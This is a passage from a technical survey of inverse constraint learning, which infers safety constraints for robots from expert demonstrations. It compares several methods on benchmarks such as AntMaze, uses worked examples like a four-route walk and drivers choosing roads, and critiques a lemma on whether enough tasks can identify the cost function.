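where $\phi$ is the permissibility of the pairs, $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is the prior. The KL term takes the place of the size penalty and also controls how spread out the distribution is.

The method had fewer violations than the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method on four of five simulated robots. On the two-legged running robot, its violation rate was zero, compared with 40%, and it collected a reward of about 3,810 before any violation, compared with about 3,020. On a swimming robot, its violation rate was still 59%, compared with 88%. The researchers attribute the gains to a policy that must satisfy every constraint sampled from the distribution, so uncertainty about the constraints makes it more cautious. On the seven-by-seven grids, the variational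 method was among those whose size control had limited effect.

Using a network also makes it less certain that the learned constraint will fall back to the prior where the demonstrations are uninformative, because the method approximates the KL term with a sum over only the state-action pairs in its dataset. For other pairs, the network extrapolates, and its output may resemble neither the prior nor anything the demonstrations support.

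In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user choose how cautious to be. They suggest thinking of $\phi(\tau)$ as the fraction of people who would judge the trajectory $\tau$ safe. The network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and produces a Beta distribution for that fraction. The user sets a confidence level $\Lambda$, and the method uses a low estimate $\phi^*$ such that the true fraction is at least $\phi^*$ with probability $\Lambda$.

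If nothing in the demonstrations resembles a trajectory, every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The low estimate is then $1-\Lambda$, which depends only on the confidence level the user sets and equals 0.3 at 70% confidence and 0.1 at 90%. If comparing the trajectory with the demonstrations instead adds the equivalent of nine observations in favor and none against, the estimates rise to 0.89 and 0.79. More demonstrations can therefore loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

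Their experiments with a simulated walking robot followed this pattern. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and then 90% reduced both violations and reward. With the confidence level fixed at 80%, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 200 and then 300 increased the reward, and the violation rate ended below 20% in all three cases.

The researchers treat a violation rate below 20% as consistent with 80% confidence. But the confidence level is meant to be the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, while the violation rate measures only how often one policy breaks the true constraint. Even if the two were comparable, the rate stayed above 30% at 70% confidence on one of their five robot tasks, balancing a pendulum.

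The guarantee they aim for is also one-sided. Under a hard constraint, a learner can meet any confidence level by forbidding everything the expert didn't do, because that is always at least as strict as the true constraint. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues address excess strictness through reward. The user specifies how much reward the policy must earn, and if it earns less, the learner requests more demonstrations.

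### Leaving unseen behavior undecided

As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey, ordinary training marks whatever the learner's policy visits as forbidden and whatever the expert visits as permitted. Where both visit the same states, the network receives conflicting updates and may misclassify safe states. Peng and Billard's positive-unlabeled constraint learning instead treats the demonstrations as examples of permitted behavior and everything else as unlabeled. It first picks out the unlabeled data that are reliably forbidden, then trains a classifier on those and the demonstrations.

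In the four-route example, only A beats the expert, so a selection rule based on reward would label A as forbidden and leave C and D out of training, which is better than labeling them forbidden too. But the trained classifier will still classify C and D, and the result will depend on how the network generalizes from A and B.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't produce a constraint at all. Their method, SafeQIL, makes unseen states less attractive instead of forbidding them. It has three main parts:

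- A *discriminator*, a network that estimates the probability $d(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations.
- A mixed reward. The more a state resembles the demonstrations, the more the task reward counts. Otherwise the learner mostly receives $\log d(s)$, which is close to zero for familiar states and about −4.6 where $d(s)=0.01$.
- A cap on optimism. In an unfamiliar state, the learner pays a penalty if it expects more future reward than the expert's step in the most similar demonstrated state would bring.

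The cap would keep a shortcut like A from looking much better than B, whether or not the lawn is open. The learner could still cross unfamiliar states to get back to familiar ones, which a ban on everything unseen would prevent. Papadopoulos and Vouros consider this ability to recover an advantage over methods that reject a whole trajectory because of one doubtful step.

A person steering simulated robots with a keyboard provided 40 demonstrations per task. The table shows average reward and safety cost over three training runs. Higher reward and lower cost are better.

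| Task | No constraint (reward / cost) | Variational method | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than the method of Anwar and colleagues on all four tasks. The variational method had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of them, but its reward collapsed on the last two. Both did much worse than the person, who never violated a constraint and earned positive rewards throughout. SafeQIL's cost also varied widely on the button task, where its standard deviation (73) was larger than its average.

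In an ablation on the goal task, removing the cap slightly lowered both the average cost (from 34.2 to 29.0) and the reward, but made the cost vary much more between runs. This casts some doubt on the cap, which made training more consistent in this test but not safer on average.

### Small by what measure

It is reasonable to prefer small constraints because most environments permit most actions, so a learner that expects few prohibitions will usually be closer to the truth than one that expects many. Each prohibition it does make is also clearly justified, because it explains why the expert gave up something better. In an example from Liu and colleagues' survey, a barrier across the middle of a grid explains why the expert takes a long way around. Barriers along the top and bottom would have little effect on the expert's behavior.

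But "few" depends on what the learner counts. Suppose, as before, that A crosses grass, D crosses gravel, and B and C are paved. The candidates include the lawn cell, the feature "grass" and the feature "unpaved", and each counts as one minimal constraint. Forbidding the lawn cell or grass removes 78.5% of the predicted trajectories. Forbidding everything unpaved also removes D and brings the total to 78.7%, so the greedy algorithm prefers it and forbids the gravel path along with the grass. The threshold of 0.1 does not prevent this because it applies to the candidate as a whole, although D alone would have fallen far below it.

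Dividing the world more finely can cause the opposite error. Suppose the lawn consists of eleven parallel strips, each with its own shortcut as good as A, and the learner's only candidates are single strips. Forbidding any one strip removes less than 9% of the predicted trajectories and improves the fit by 0.093, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm stops before it forbids anything. Forbidding all eleven would improve the fit by 3.7, far more than eleven times the threshold. Adding "grass" to the list of features solves the problem, but the designer has then supplied much of the constraint that the algorithm was meant to learn.

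### What a small constraint leaves open

As we saw with the feasible cost set, a minimal constraint omits every prohibition that did not lower the expert's reward. These omissions can cause harm even in the original task. Suppose C is closed. The smallest constraint that makes B optimal forbids only A, and under it C is as good as B. A learner that follows the maximum-entropy model under this constraint will take C on almost half of its trips. On those trips it will earn the same reward as the expert but break the true rule. A learner that forbade everything unseen would have avoided C.

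Choosing the smallest constraint settles both how many prohibitions there are and how cautiously to act. These are separate questions, and a learner with a probability distribution over constraints can answer them separately. Suppose entering a forbidden cell does 1,000 units of harm and needlessly avoiding a permitted one does 10. The learner should then avoid a cell if the probability that it is forbidden exceeds $10/1{,}010$, or about 1%. With the 1% prior, D's probability is 1.2%, so the learner should avoid D even though the most probable constraint permits it. If entering a forbidden cell does only 100 units of harm, the cutoff rises to about 9%, and the learner can use D but should still avoid C.

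## Demonstrations of several tasks under one shared constraint

Preferring small constraints can settle whether route D is permitted, but only by assumption. A second task can provide evidence if it gives the expert a reason to take D. The expert will then either take D, which shows that D is permitted, or accept a lower reward, which suggests that D is forbidden.

Suppose the expert carries a letter on some trips, and the only mailbox is on D. Posting the letter is worth 7, so D's total reward rises from −8 to −1. The rewards stay at −2 for A and −4 for B and C, and the rules are the same on every trip. The first task left four possible constraints, all of which forbid A. If the expert is optimal and the constraint is hard, its choice on the letter trip shows the following.

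| Choice with the letter | What it shows by itself | Constraints that fit both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| D | D is permitted | Forbid A, or A and C |
| B | A and D are forbidden | Forbid A and D, or all three |
| C | C is permitted, A and D are forbidden | Forbid A and D |
| A | A is permitted, D is forbidden | None |

If the expert takes A, no hard constraint explains both trips, so either the expert made a mistake or the rules differ between the tasks. If it takes D or B, we still don't know whether C is allowed, because neither task made C better than B. A third task could settle that by making C worth a small detour, for example with a newspaper stand.

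The second task also gives much stronger evidence when the expert is noisy. With A and C already forbidden, ten demonstrations of B in the first task favored forbidding D by only 1.2 to 1. A single demonstration of B on a letter trip favors it by about 21 to 1, because under the maximum-entropy model the expert would take D on that trip 95% of the time if D were open.

### The game for one task

Kim and colleagues build their multi-task method on the game between a policy player and a constraint player. For a single task, the learner has the reward $r$, recordings of the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate cost functions that includes the true one, $c^*$. Let $J(\pi,f)$ be the expected total of $f$ over a run of $T$ steps. The learner's problem is

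$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le J(\pi_E,c)\ \text{ for every } c\in\mathcal F .$$

The learner doesn't know which candidate is true, so its policy must cost no more than the expert's under all of them. The algorithm approaches this in rounds:

1. Train a policy $\pi_i$ to earn as much reward as possible while costing no more than the expert under the current cost function $c_i$. The training subtracts $\lambda c_i$ from the reward and raises $\lambda$ whenever the policy is over budget.
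2. Choose the next cost function to make the policies from all rounds so far cost as much more than the expert as possible. A regularizer keeps the choice from changing too abruptly.
3. After $N$ rounds, return whichever cost function does best on validation data.

The guarantee depends on *regret*, which is how much better the constraint player would have done by using the best single cost function in every round. Let $\rho$ be the average regret per step. Kim and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the $N$ cost functions, the policy trained under it satisfies

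$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\rho T\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r).$$

The reward half holds because the expert always meets a budget equal to its own cost, so the best policy within that budget earns at least as much reward as the expert. For the safety half, each policy's cost is no higher than the expert's under the cost function chosen in that round. If the policies' costs under $c^*$ stayed well above the expert's, the constraint player would have done much better by choosing $c^*$ every round, so its regret would be large. Standard methods for choosing the cost function prevent this by driving the average regret toward zero as the rounds continue.

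Neither half requires the expert to be optimal, which is a real advantage over the argument that every better route must be forbidden.

The theorem doesn't identify which round produced the good cost function. Since the safety bound also holds on average over the rounds, a learner could pick one of the $N$ policies at random for each run and have the same guarantee. That would be enough to match the expert on the old task, but it wouldn't give a constraint for a new one.

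### One constraint player for many tasks

The multi-task game has $K$ tasks with different known rewards $r^1,\dots,r^K$, and assumes that the dynamics and the constraint are the same in all of them. Each task has its own policy player, but there is only one constraint player:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\ \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\ \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K>0}\ \sum_{k=1}^K\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big].$$

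The algorithm first discards every candidate cost function under which any expert has a total cost above zero. In each round, it trains one policy per task with a budget of zero, then chooses the cost function that maximizes the policies' excess cost over the experts, summed over all tasks and rounds.

The four routes show what the sum changes. With only the first task and no constraint yet in place, the constraint player's payoff included $+0.002\,c_D$, so it gained slightly by forbidding D. Now add the letter task, and suppose the expert takes D. A maximum-entropy policy player would take D on about 68% of letter trips, while the expert takes it on all of them. The payoff for the two tasks together is

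$$1.036\,c_A+0.140\,c_C-0.317\,c_D .$$

The constraint player now loses by assigning D a cost. If costs can't be negative, discarding candidates also rules out a cost on D, because any such cost would put the expert over budget. But the constraint player still gains by forbidding C, which the expert took in neither task.

Adding tasks therefore doesn't change how the method treats unseen behavior, but it leaves less behavior unseen. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows this for an idealized version of the method. The best possible classifier gives each state a cost equal to the logarithm of the ratio of how often the learner visits it to how often the expert does. The cost is infinite wherever the learner goes and the expert doesn't. With several tasks, the method adds the experts' visits together, so one visit by any expert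 keeps the cost finite.

For this classifier to forbid only unsafe states, every safe state must appear in some expert's runs. Qadri and colleagues trained on about 200 start-goal pairs and attribute their classification errors to parts of the state space that the experts covered poorly. They didn't use more pairs because the method trains a full reinforcement learning policy for each task.

Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda^k$ because a fixed penalty doesn't work as a prohibition. In the original task, a penalty of just over 2 makes crossing the lawn worse than taking B. If a later task put a prize worth 50 on the lawn, the penalty would have to exceed 52, and a learner that kept the first penalty would cross the lawn. Kim and colleagues say this separate scaling is why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled demonstrations isn't enough.

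### Can enough tasks identify the cost function?

Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which the experts' behavior would determine $c^*$ everywhere. Expected cost is linear in a policy's occupancy measure, which has $|S||A|$ entries. If a constraint is *saturated*, meaning that the expert would earn more reward without it, the expert's occupancy measure lies on the plane where cost equals the budget. With enough experts on this plane, the learner can work out the plane's orientation and therefore the direction of the cost function, which is perpendicular to the plane.

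Their lemma applies to $|S||A|$ different optimal experts under two conditions. Each expert's occupancy measure must lie in the relative interior of the set of possible ones, which means that the expert uses every action in every reachable state at least occasionally. And no expert's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others. Then $c^*$ is, up to scaling, the only vector perpendicular to all the differences $\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \mu_2-\mu_3,\dots$ between the experts' occupancy measures.

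Counting dimensions, which the paper doesn't do, shows that this conclusion is too strong. Discounted occupancy measures satisfy one Bellman flow equality per state. Subtracting the equalities for two experts cancels the starting distribution, so their difference $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\sum_a\Delta(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\Delta(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

These are $|S|$ independent equations, so the differences lie in a space of dimension $|S||A|-|S|=|S|(|A|-1)$. The experts all have the same total cost, so the differences are also perpendicular to $c^*$, which removes one more dimension. At least $|S|+1$ independent vectors are therefore perpendicular to every difference, but the lemma allows only one.

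One of these vectors is $c^*$, and the other $|S|$ dimensions are potential shaping. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes the space of shaping terms as perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures. Therefore, no number of experts can distinguish $c^*$ from a shaped version of it.

In an example with one state and four actions, four drivers choose among four roads each day. Roads 1 and 2 pass a school, and a driver may use them on at most half of all trips. They are equally fast, and both are faster than roads 3 and 4, so any driver who uses roads 1 and 2 on exactly half of all trips is optimal.

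| Driver | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Road 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Second | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Third | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Fourth | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

The drivers satisfy every condition of the lemma, but a cost on roads 1 and 2, a cost on roads 3 and 4, and an equal cost on all four roads are each perpendicular to all the differences. The percentages alone therefore fit a limit on either pair of roads equally well. The known reward implies that the limit is on roads 1 and 2, because the drivers would gain from using those roads more often and would gain nothing from using the other two.

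The argument also needs a stronger condition than the one about mixtures. It needs *affine independence*, which means that no expert's occupancy measure is a weighted sum of the others' with weights that add up to 1, even if some weights are negative. The fourth driver isn't a mixture of the others, because mixtures can't have negative weights, but the fourth row equals the second plus the third minus the first, so it adds no information. The occupancy measures of any number of experts could lie on a circle without any of them being a mixture of the others, and their differences would still span only two dimensions.

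A corrected version of the lemma therefore needs fewer experts but has a weaker conclusion. If every state is reachable, $|S|(|A|-1)$ affinely independent experts who saturate the constraint determine $c^*$ up to scale and potential shaping. The reward or a known violation then determines the sign. In the example, this requires three drivers.

The argument for the lemma refers to the flow equalities, but the paper's setting has a finite horizon of $T$ steps and no discounting. Over a fixed number of steps, the total visits to each state don't have to satisfy those equalities, because different policies can end in different states. Some shaping may then become detectable, which complicates the count. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a time-independent reward on a finite horizon.

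But every policy still takes exactly $T$ steps, so the entries of each difference add up to zero, and a constant cost is perpendicular to all of them. The lemma therefore fails on a finite horizon too, and the four drivers are a counterexample for any number of trips. If a learner knows that the budget is zero, it can rule out the constant by requiring the experts' total costs to be zero, not just equal.

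Even the corrected lemma rarely applies to perfect optimizers. A theorem in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) implies that a perfectly optimal expert can be in the relative interior only if the reward is a multiple of the cost plus a shaping term. The drivers meet this condition because the fast roads are exactly the restricted ones. But if the reward has this form and the learner knows it, one task with a saturated constraint reveals the cost up to scale and shaping, so the other experts are unnecessary. Maximum-entropy experts fit the lemma better because they use every action with some probability.

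The lemma doesn't apply to hard constraints, such as closed lawns or the walls of a maze. An expert in the relative interior uses every available state-action pair, which an expert obeying a hard constraint can't do.

### Enough tasks to do well on average

Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal. It would require optimal experts performing a large and very varied set of tasks, and the learned costs need to be correct only where future tasks will lead the learner.

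They therefore give a statistical condition as well. Suppose tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For each candidate $c$, let $V(c)$ be the average amount by which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's over all tasks in the distribution. The learner can only estimate this average from the $K$ tasks it has seen. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all its estimates are within $\epsilon$ of the true values if

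$$K\ \ge\ O\!\left(\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}\cdot\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, while adding candidates has a much smaller effect. Suppose costs range from 0 to 1 and the learner wants an error of at most 0.1 per step, with 95% confidence. Using the constants in the paper's proof, it needs about 2,100 tasks to choose among 1,000 candidates. If the candidates are all the sets of forbidden cells on a 100-cell grid, it needs about 14,600 tasks.

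A new task has no expert whose cost could serve as the budget, so the learner uses a budget of zero. Kim and colleagues assume that the experts' average true cost is at most zero and that every candidate permits at least one policy. Let $\alpha=\epsilon/T$ be the error per step. Under these assumptions, with high probability, one of the cost functions the algorithm finds leads to policies whose true cost exceeds the experts' by at most $(\rho+3\alpha)T$ on average, and whose reward falls short by at most $2\alpha T$.

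The reward bound limits how much the learned constraint can forbid unnecessarily. The algorithm keeps only candidate constraints that permit all $K$ experts. A candidate that would block the expert in a large share of new tasks would probably have blocked at least one of these $K$ experts and been discarded.

But the bounds are loose. With 2,100 tasks, $\alpha=0.1$ and runs of 1,000 steps, the extra cost could still be 300 out of a possible 1,000, even with no regret. With ten tasks and 1,000 candidates, the bound exceeds the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing. The bounds also cover only the average, so a rare task could still go badly wrong.

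### Speed limits and boundaries

The experiments with a single task used a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving in one direction. In the first test its speed could not exceed 0.75, and in the second it had to stay on one side of a line with a slope of 0.5. The learner had 20 expert trajectories and knew the form of the constraint, which was a linear function of velocity in the first test and of position in the second.

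The table compares the results after ten rounds with those from a version of Chou and colleagues' sampling method. The last two columns show the difference from the expert, so higher reward and lower cost are better.

| Constraint and method | Error in the learned limit | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Kim and colleagues | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, version of Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
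| Speed, Kim and colleagues | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, version of Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

The game recovered both limits almost exactly from one task, largely because the form of the constraint was known and only one number had to be learned in each test. The comparison provides less evidence about the original sampling method because Kim and colleagues changed two parts of it. They searched over policies because sampling better trajectories evenly was infeasible for runs of more than 1,000 steps, and they replaced the exact solver with a regression.

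In the test with noisy experts mentioned earlier, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.7 for speed and 0.5 for position. The learner still matched the expert's safety and reward, as the theorem predicts. But the theorem compares the learner only with the expert it learned from, so if noise makes the expert break the rule more often, the learner may too.

### Ten tasks in a maze

The multi-task experiment used AntMaze, a standard benchmark in which the four-legged robot walks through a maze. Kim and colleagues made the maze more complex and let the robot pass through walls, with each step inside a wall counting as a constraint violation of 1. The rightmost column had ten cells, each the goal of one task, and every task had two starting positions on the left. The learner received the goals but not the walls, and it represented the constraint with a neural network.

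Kim and colleagues compared four ways of using the demonstrations and published the resulting maps of a ten-by-ten grid with 36 wall cells and 64 open cells. All four maps forbid every wall cell, so they differ only in how many open cells they wrongly forbid.

| Training method | Open cells marked as wall | Goals marked as wall |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 of 64 | 7 of 10 |
| Average of ten single-task networks | 16 of 64 | 6 of 10 |
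| Maximum of ten single-task networks | 33 of 64 | 10 of 10 |
| One network trained on all ten tasks | 0 of 64 | 0 of 10 |

Averaging the single-task networks or taking their maximum fails because each network was trained on only one expert. Most of the networks were not trained on a demonstration that reaches a particular goal, so in an average they can outweigh the one that was. Taking the maximum is worse, because it marks a cell as wall if any one network does.

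The comparison leaves out the minimum, which is the most natural way to combine the networks. If every expert obeys the same hard constraint, any cell an expert used must be permitted, so a cell should count as wall only if all ten networks mark it. Taking the minimum might have removed many of the false walls without any joint training, but it could also have lost real walls if some network had missed them.

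The joint network's map is the clearest evidence that varied tasks reduce over-conservatism. But the tasks suited this maze well, since their goals required an expert to visit every cell of the rightmost column. The policies were also tested only on the ten training tasks, not on new goals. On those training tasks, they matched the experts' reward and violations after one round.

### Safety filters built on a learned constraint

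*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a variation of this method to build safety filters. A *control barrier function* $B(x)$ is at least zero in a set of safe states $x$. The filter changes an ordinary controller's proposed action as little as possible so that $\dot B\ge-\kappa B$, where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. $B$ may fall quickly while it is large, but it must stop falling when it reaches zero, so the system stays in the safe set.

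Training a neural network to represent $B$ requires states labeled safe or unsafe, and the learned constraint supplies the labels. Instead of a reward, the learner has a *reference controller*, which pursues the goal without regard for safety. The learner runs this controller with a filter, then trains a constraint network to give high values to the states it visited and low values to the expert's. It repeats this process, and states whose value exceeds a threshold count as unsafe.

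The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure and the percentage that reached the goal. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats states on the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The last column shows results for the same kind of filter trained with the true labels.

| System | ROCBF (failed / reached goal) | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
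| Point robot and a round obstacle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with limited steering | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

On the first three systems, the learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones. The quadrotor still crashed in about one run in six, partly because a shortcut used during training replaced the filter with a coarse search over possible actions. Without the shortcut, crashes fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%.

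These results are better evidence for the game between policies and constraints than for using several tasks. Yang and Sibai explain how to extend their algorithm to several reference controllers, but each experiment had one type of task, with varying starting states and, for the point robot, varying goals. The point robot's demonstrations stayed fairly close to the obstacle, and the network also marked open space farther away as unsafe, as Yang and Sibai expected. They also warn that if the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons unrelated to safety, the method will forbid the safe states that the expert skipped.

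Performance also depended heavily on the threshold, which the paper sets at 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the system. It suggests trying values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that works best on validation data. If "best" means the fewest collisions, choosing the threshold requires already knowing what counts as a collision, but the method is meant for cases where the unsafe states are hard to specify.

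### Tasks that are too alike

The number of tasks matters less than how they differ. If the letter were worth only 3, D's reward would be −5, and an optimal expert would still prefer B. The second task would then add no information, however many similar tasks were included. The statistical guarantee would still hold, but only for future tasks from the same distribution, where the learner would have no reason to take D either.

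Tasks can also differ enough in theory but not in practice. If two experts' occupancy measures differ by 1% and the estimates are off by 2%, the estimated difference is mostly noise, even though the true measures are affinely independent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study a similar problem for rewards, with two experts who share a reward but act in slightly different environments. Any difference between the environments, however small, passes a yes-or-no test of independence, but if the difference is very small, the exact opposite of the true reward makes both experts look nearly optimal, and a learner that adopts it does badly in a third environment. They propose measuring how different the environments are by the angles between the spaces of shaping terms. A similar measure for tasks would be more useful than a count of tasks.

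Another remedy is to let the learner choose the tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that people usually record demonstrations without constraint learning in mind, so many are uninformative. Its algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to sample several constraints that fit the existing data. Where these constraints differ, the true constraint is still uncertain, so the algorithm requests demonstrations with starting points and goals that should reduce this uncertainty. In the four-route example, such a learner would request a trip that makes C better than B.

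### Rules that differ between tasks

If the tasks don't share the constraint, combining them can make the learner too permissive. Suppose the letter carrier may use D, but ordinary walkers may not. The expert takes D on the letter trip, so the learner concludes that D is open to everyone. Nothing in the demonstrations contradicts this, because ordinary walkers had no reason to take the detour.

If the letter carrier takes A, no single hard constraint can explain why the ordinary walker avoids it. A learner that assumes optimal experts can detect this conflict, because it will find that no constraint fits both demonstrations. The multi-task game accepts suboptimal experts, so it does not detect the conflict. With non-negative costs, it discards every candidate that forbids the lawn and treats the ordinary walker as having missed a shortcut.

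The obvious solution is to learn a separate constraint for each type of expert. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues does this by sorting the demonstrations by agent. But each constraint is then learned from fewer demonstrations and tasks, so more behavior is unseen. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also sorts unlabeled demonstrations into groups, but by the experts' preferences. Because it assumes that all groups share the same constraints, it would treat a place that only one of two groups may enter as permitted for both.

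## When the reward is unknown as well

Almost every method so far requires the expert's reward. Without it, a learner can't tell whether the expert is forbidden to do something or doesn't want to. In the four-route example, a person who always takes B instead of the shorter route A may be obeying a rule or may dislike walking on grass. If the dislike lowers A's reward by more than 2, B has the higher reward even when the lawn is open.

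More demonstrations of B barely help the learner tell a prohibition from a dislike. Suppose the dislike lowers A's reward from −2 to −12. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta=1$, this person would take A on only about one trip in 6,000 if every route were open. Ten demonstrations of B therefore favor a prohibition over this dislike by only 1.002 to 1, whereas they favored forbidding A by about 4.8 million to 1 when the learner knew that A was worth −2.

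The robot in the corridor raises the same problem. If it stops at 6 m, a wall may have blocked its way to a marker at 10 m, or the marker may be at 6 m.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If someone put a prize worth 50 on the lawn, a person who merely dislikes grass would fetch it, while a person obeying a rule would not. Which explanation is right also matters when a robot learns from one person and works for another, because the rule applies to both people and the dislike may not.

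*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* assumes a known reward for this reason. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe learning the reward and the constraints together as relatively unexplored, and warn that it makes an already ambiguous problem much more ambiguous.

Watching people with different tastes helps identify a constraint more than watching one person for longer. Suppose half of all walkers dislike grass enough to avoid an open lawn, and the other half would always cross it. If one walker avoids the lawn on ten trips, the evidence favors a prohibition by 2 to 1, and the trips after the first add nothing. If ten walkers avoid it on one trip each, the evidence favors a prohibition by 1,024 to 1. This assumes that the walkers' reasons for avoiding the lawn are independent, which would be false if the lawn were muddy, since all ten might then avoid it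 without any rule.

### What behavior reveals about a reward

Even without constraints, behavior doesn't fully determine a reward. Cao and colleagues consider an expert who maximizes reward plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of its choices, which makes it noisy in the same way as the maximum-entropy model. They prove that the rewards consistent with such an expert's policy $\pi$ are exactly

$$r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi(a|s)+\eta(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\eta(s'),$$

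where $\eta$ can be any function of the state. The terms with $\eta$ are potential shaping, so the reward is identifiable up to shaping. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A reward has $|S||A|$ entries, and the policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves one free number per state.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general state and action spaces, where the reward can also take any value in places the expert has no chance of visiting.

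Noise is informative because the logarithm turns the expert's choice frequencies into differences in reward. With all four routes open and $\beta=1$, the expert takes A about 7.4 times as often as B, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, the difference in their rewards. But the formula requires every action to have a positive probability. As the probability of A approaches zero, its inferred reward falls toward minus infinity. A hard prohibition therefore looks like an infinitely strong dislike, which no finite set of demonstrations can distinguish from a very strong one.

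Cao and colleagues show that the behavior of two experts with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way. In the earlier example with an indoor and an outdoor state, shaping added 1 for staying in, 0 for going out, 2 for staying out and 3 for coming in. An expert with $\gamma=0.5$ behaves the same way after this change. For a second expert with $\gamma=0.9$, no potential produces those four numbers, because the two "stay" entries would require potentials of 10 and 20, and going out would then have to add −8 instead of 0. The change would alter the second expert's behavior, so the learner could detect it.

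Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a computable test. They combine both experts' transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix with $2|S|$ columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. If only the discount factors differ, the test depends on how differently the actions move the expert between states, and the two-state example passes it. A learner that knows the reward depends only on the state can identify the reward from a single expert under the same condition.

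They also prove that some rewards remain unidentifiable no matter how many experts the learner observes. This happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the expert's actions. A driver may enjoy sunshine, but no choice of road brings more of it, so the driver's choices can't reveal how much they enjoy it.

### What a binding constraint hides

All these results assume that the experts act without constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add constraints that the learner already knows, and ask what it can still infer about the reward. Let $c_1,\dots,c_n$ be the cost functions, and call a constraint *active* if the expert has used its whole budget. For an expert with the same entropy bonus, their theorem says that the consistent rewards are

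$$r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi(a|s)+\text{shaping}+\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\lambda_i\,c_i(s,a),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

The last term, which is new, allows the learner to add any non-negative multiple of each active cost function to the reward. An expert who has used the whole budget can't incur any more cost, so adding reward in proportion to cost doesn't change the expert's optimal behavior. The set of all such sums is a *cone*, and the cost functions that span it are the gradients of the constraints with respect to the occupancy measure.

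In their example, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and may use the second at most 75% of the time. With $\beta=1$ and no limit, the expert would use it 88% of the time, so the limit holds it to 75%. A learner that ignores the limit sees odds of 3 to 1 and infers that the rewards differ by $\log 3$, or about 1.10. A learner that knows about the limit can conclude only that they differ by at least 1.10, because any larger difference, whether 2 or 200, produces the same behavior.

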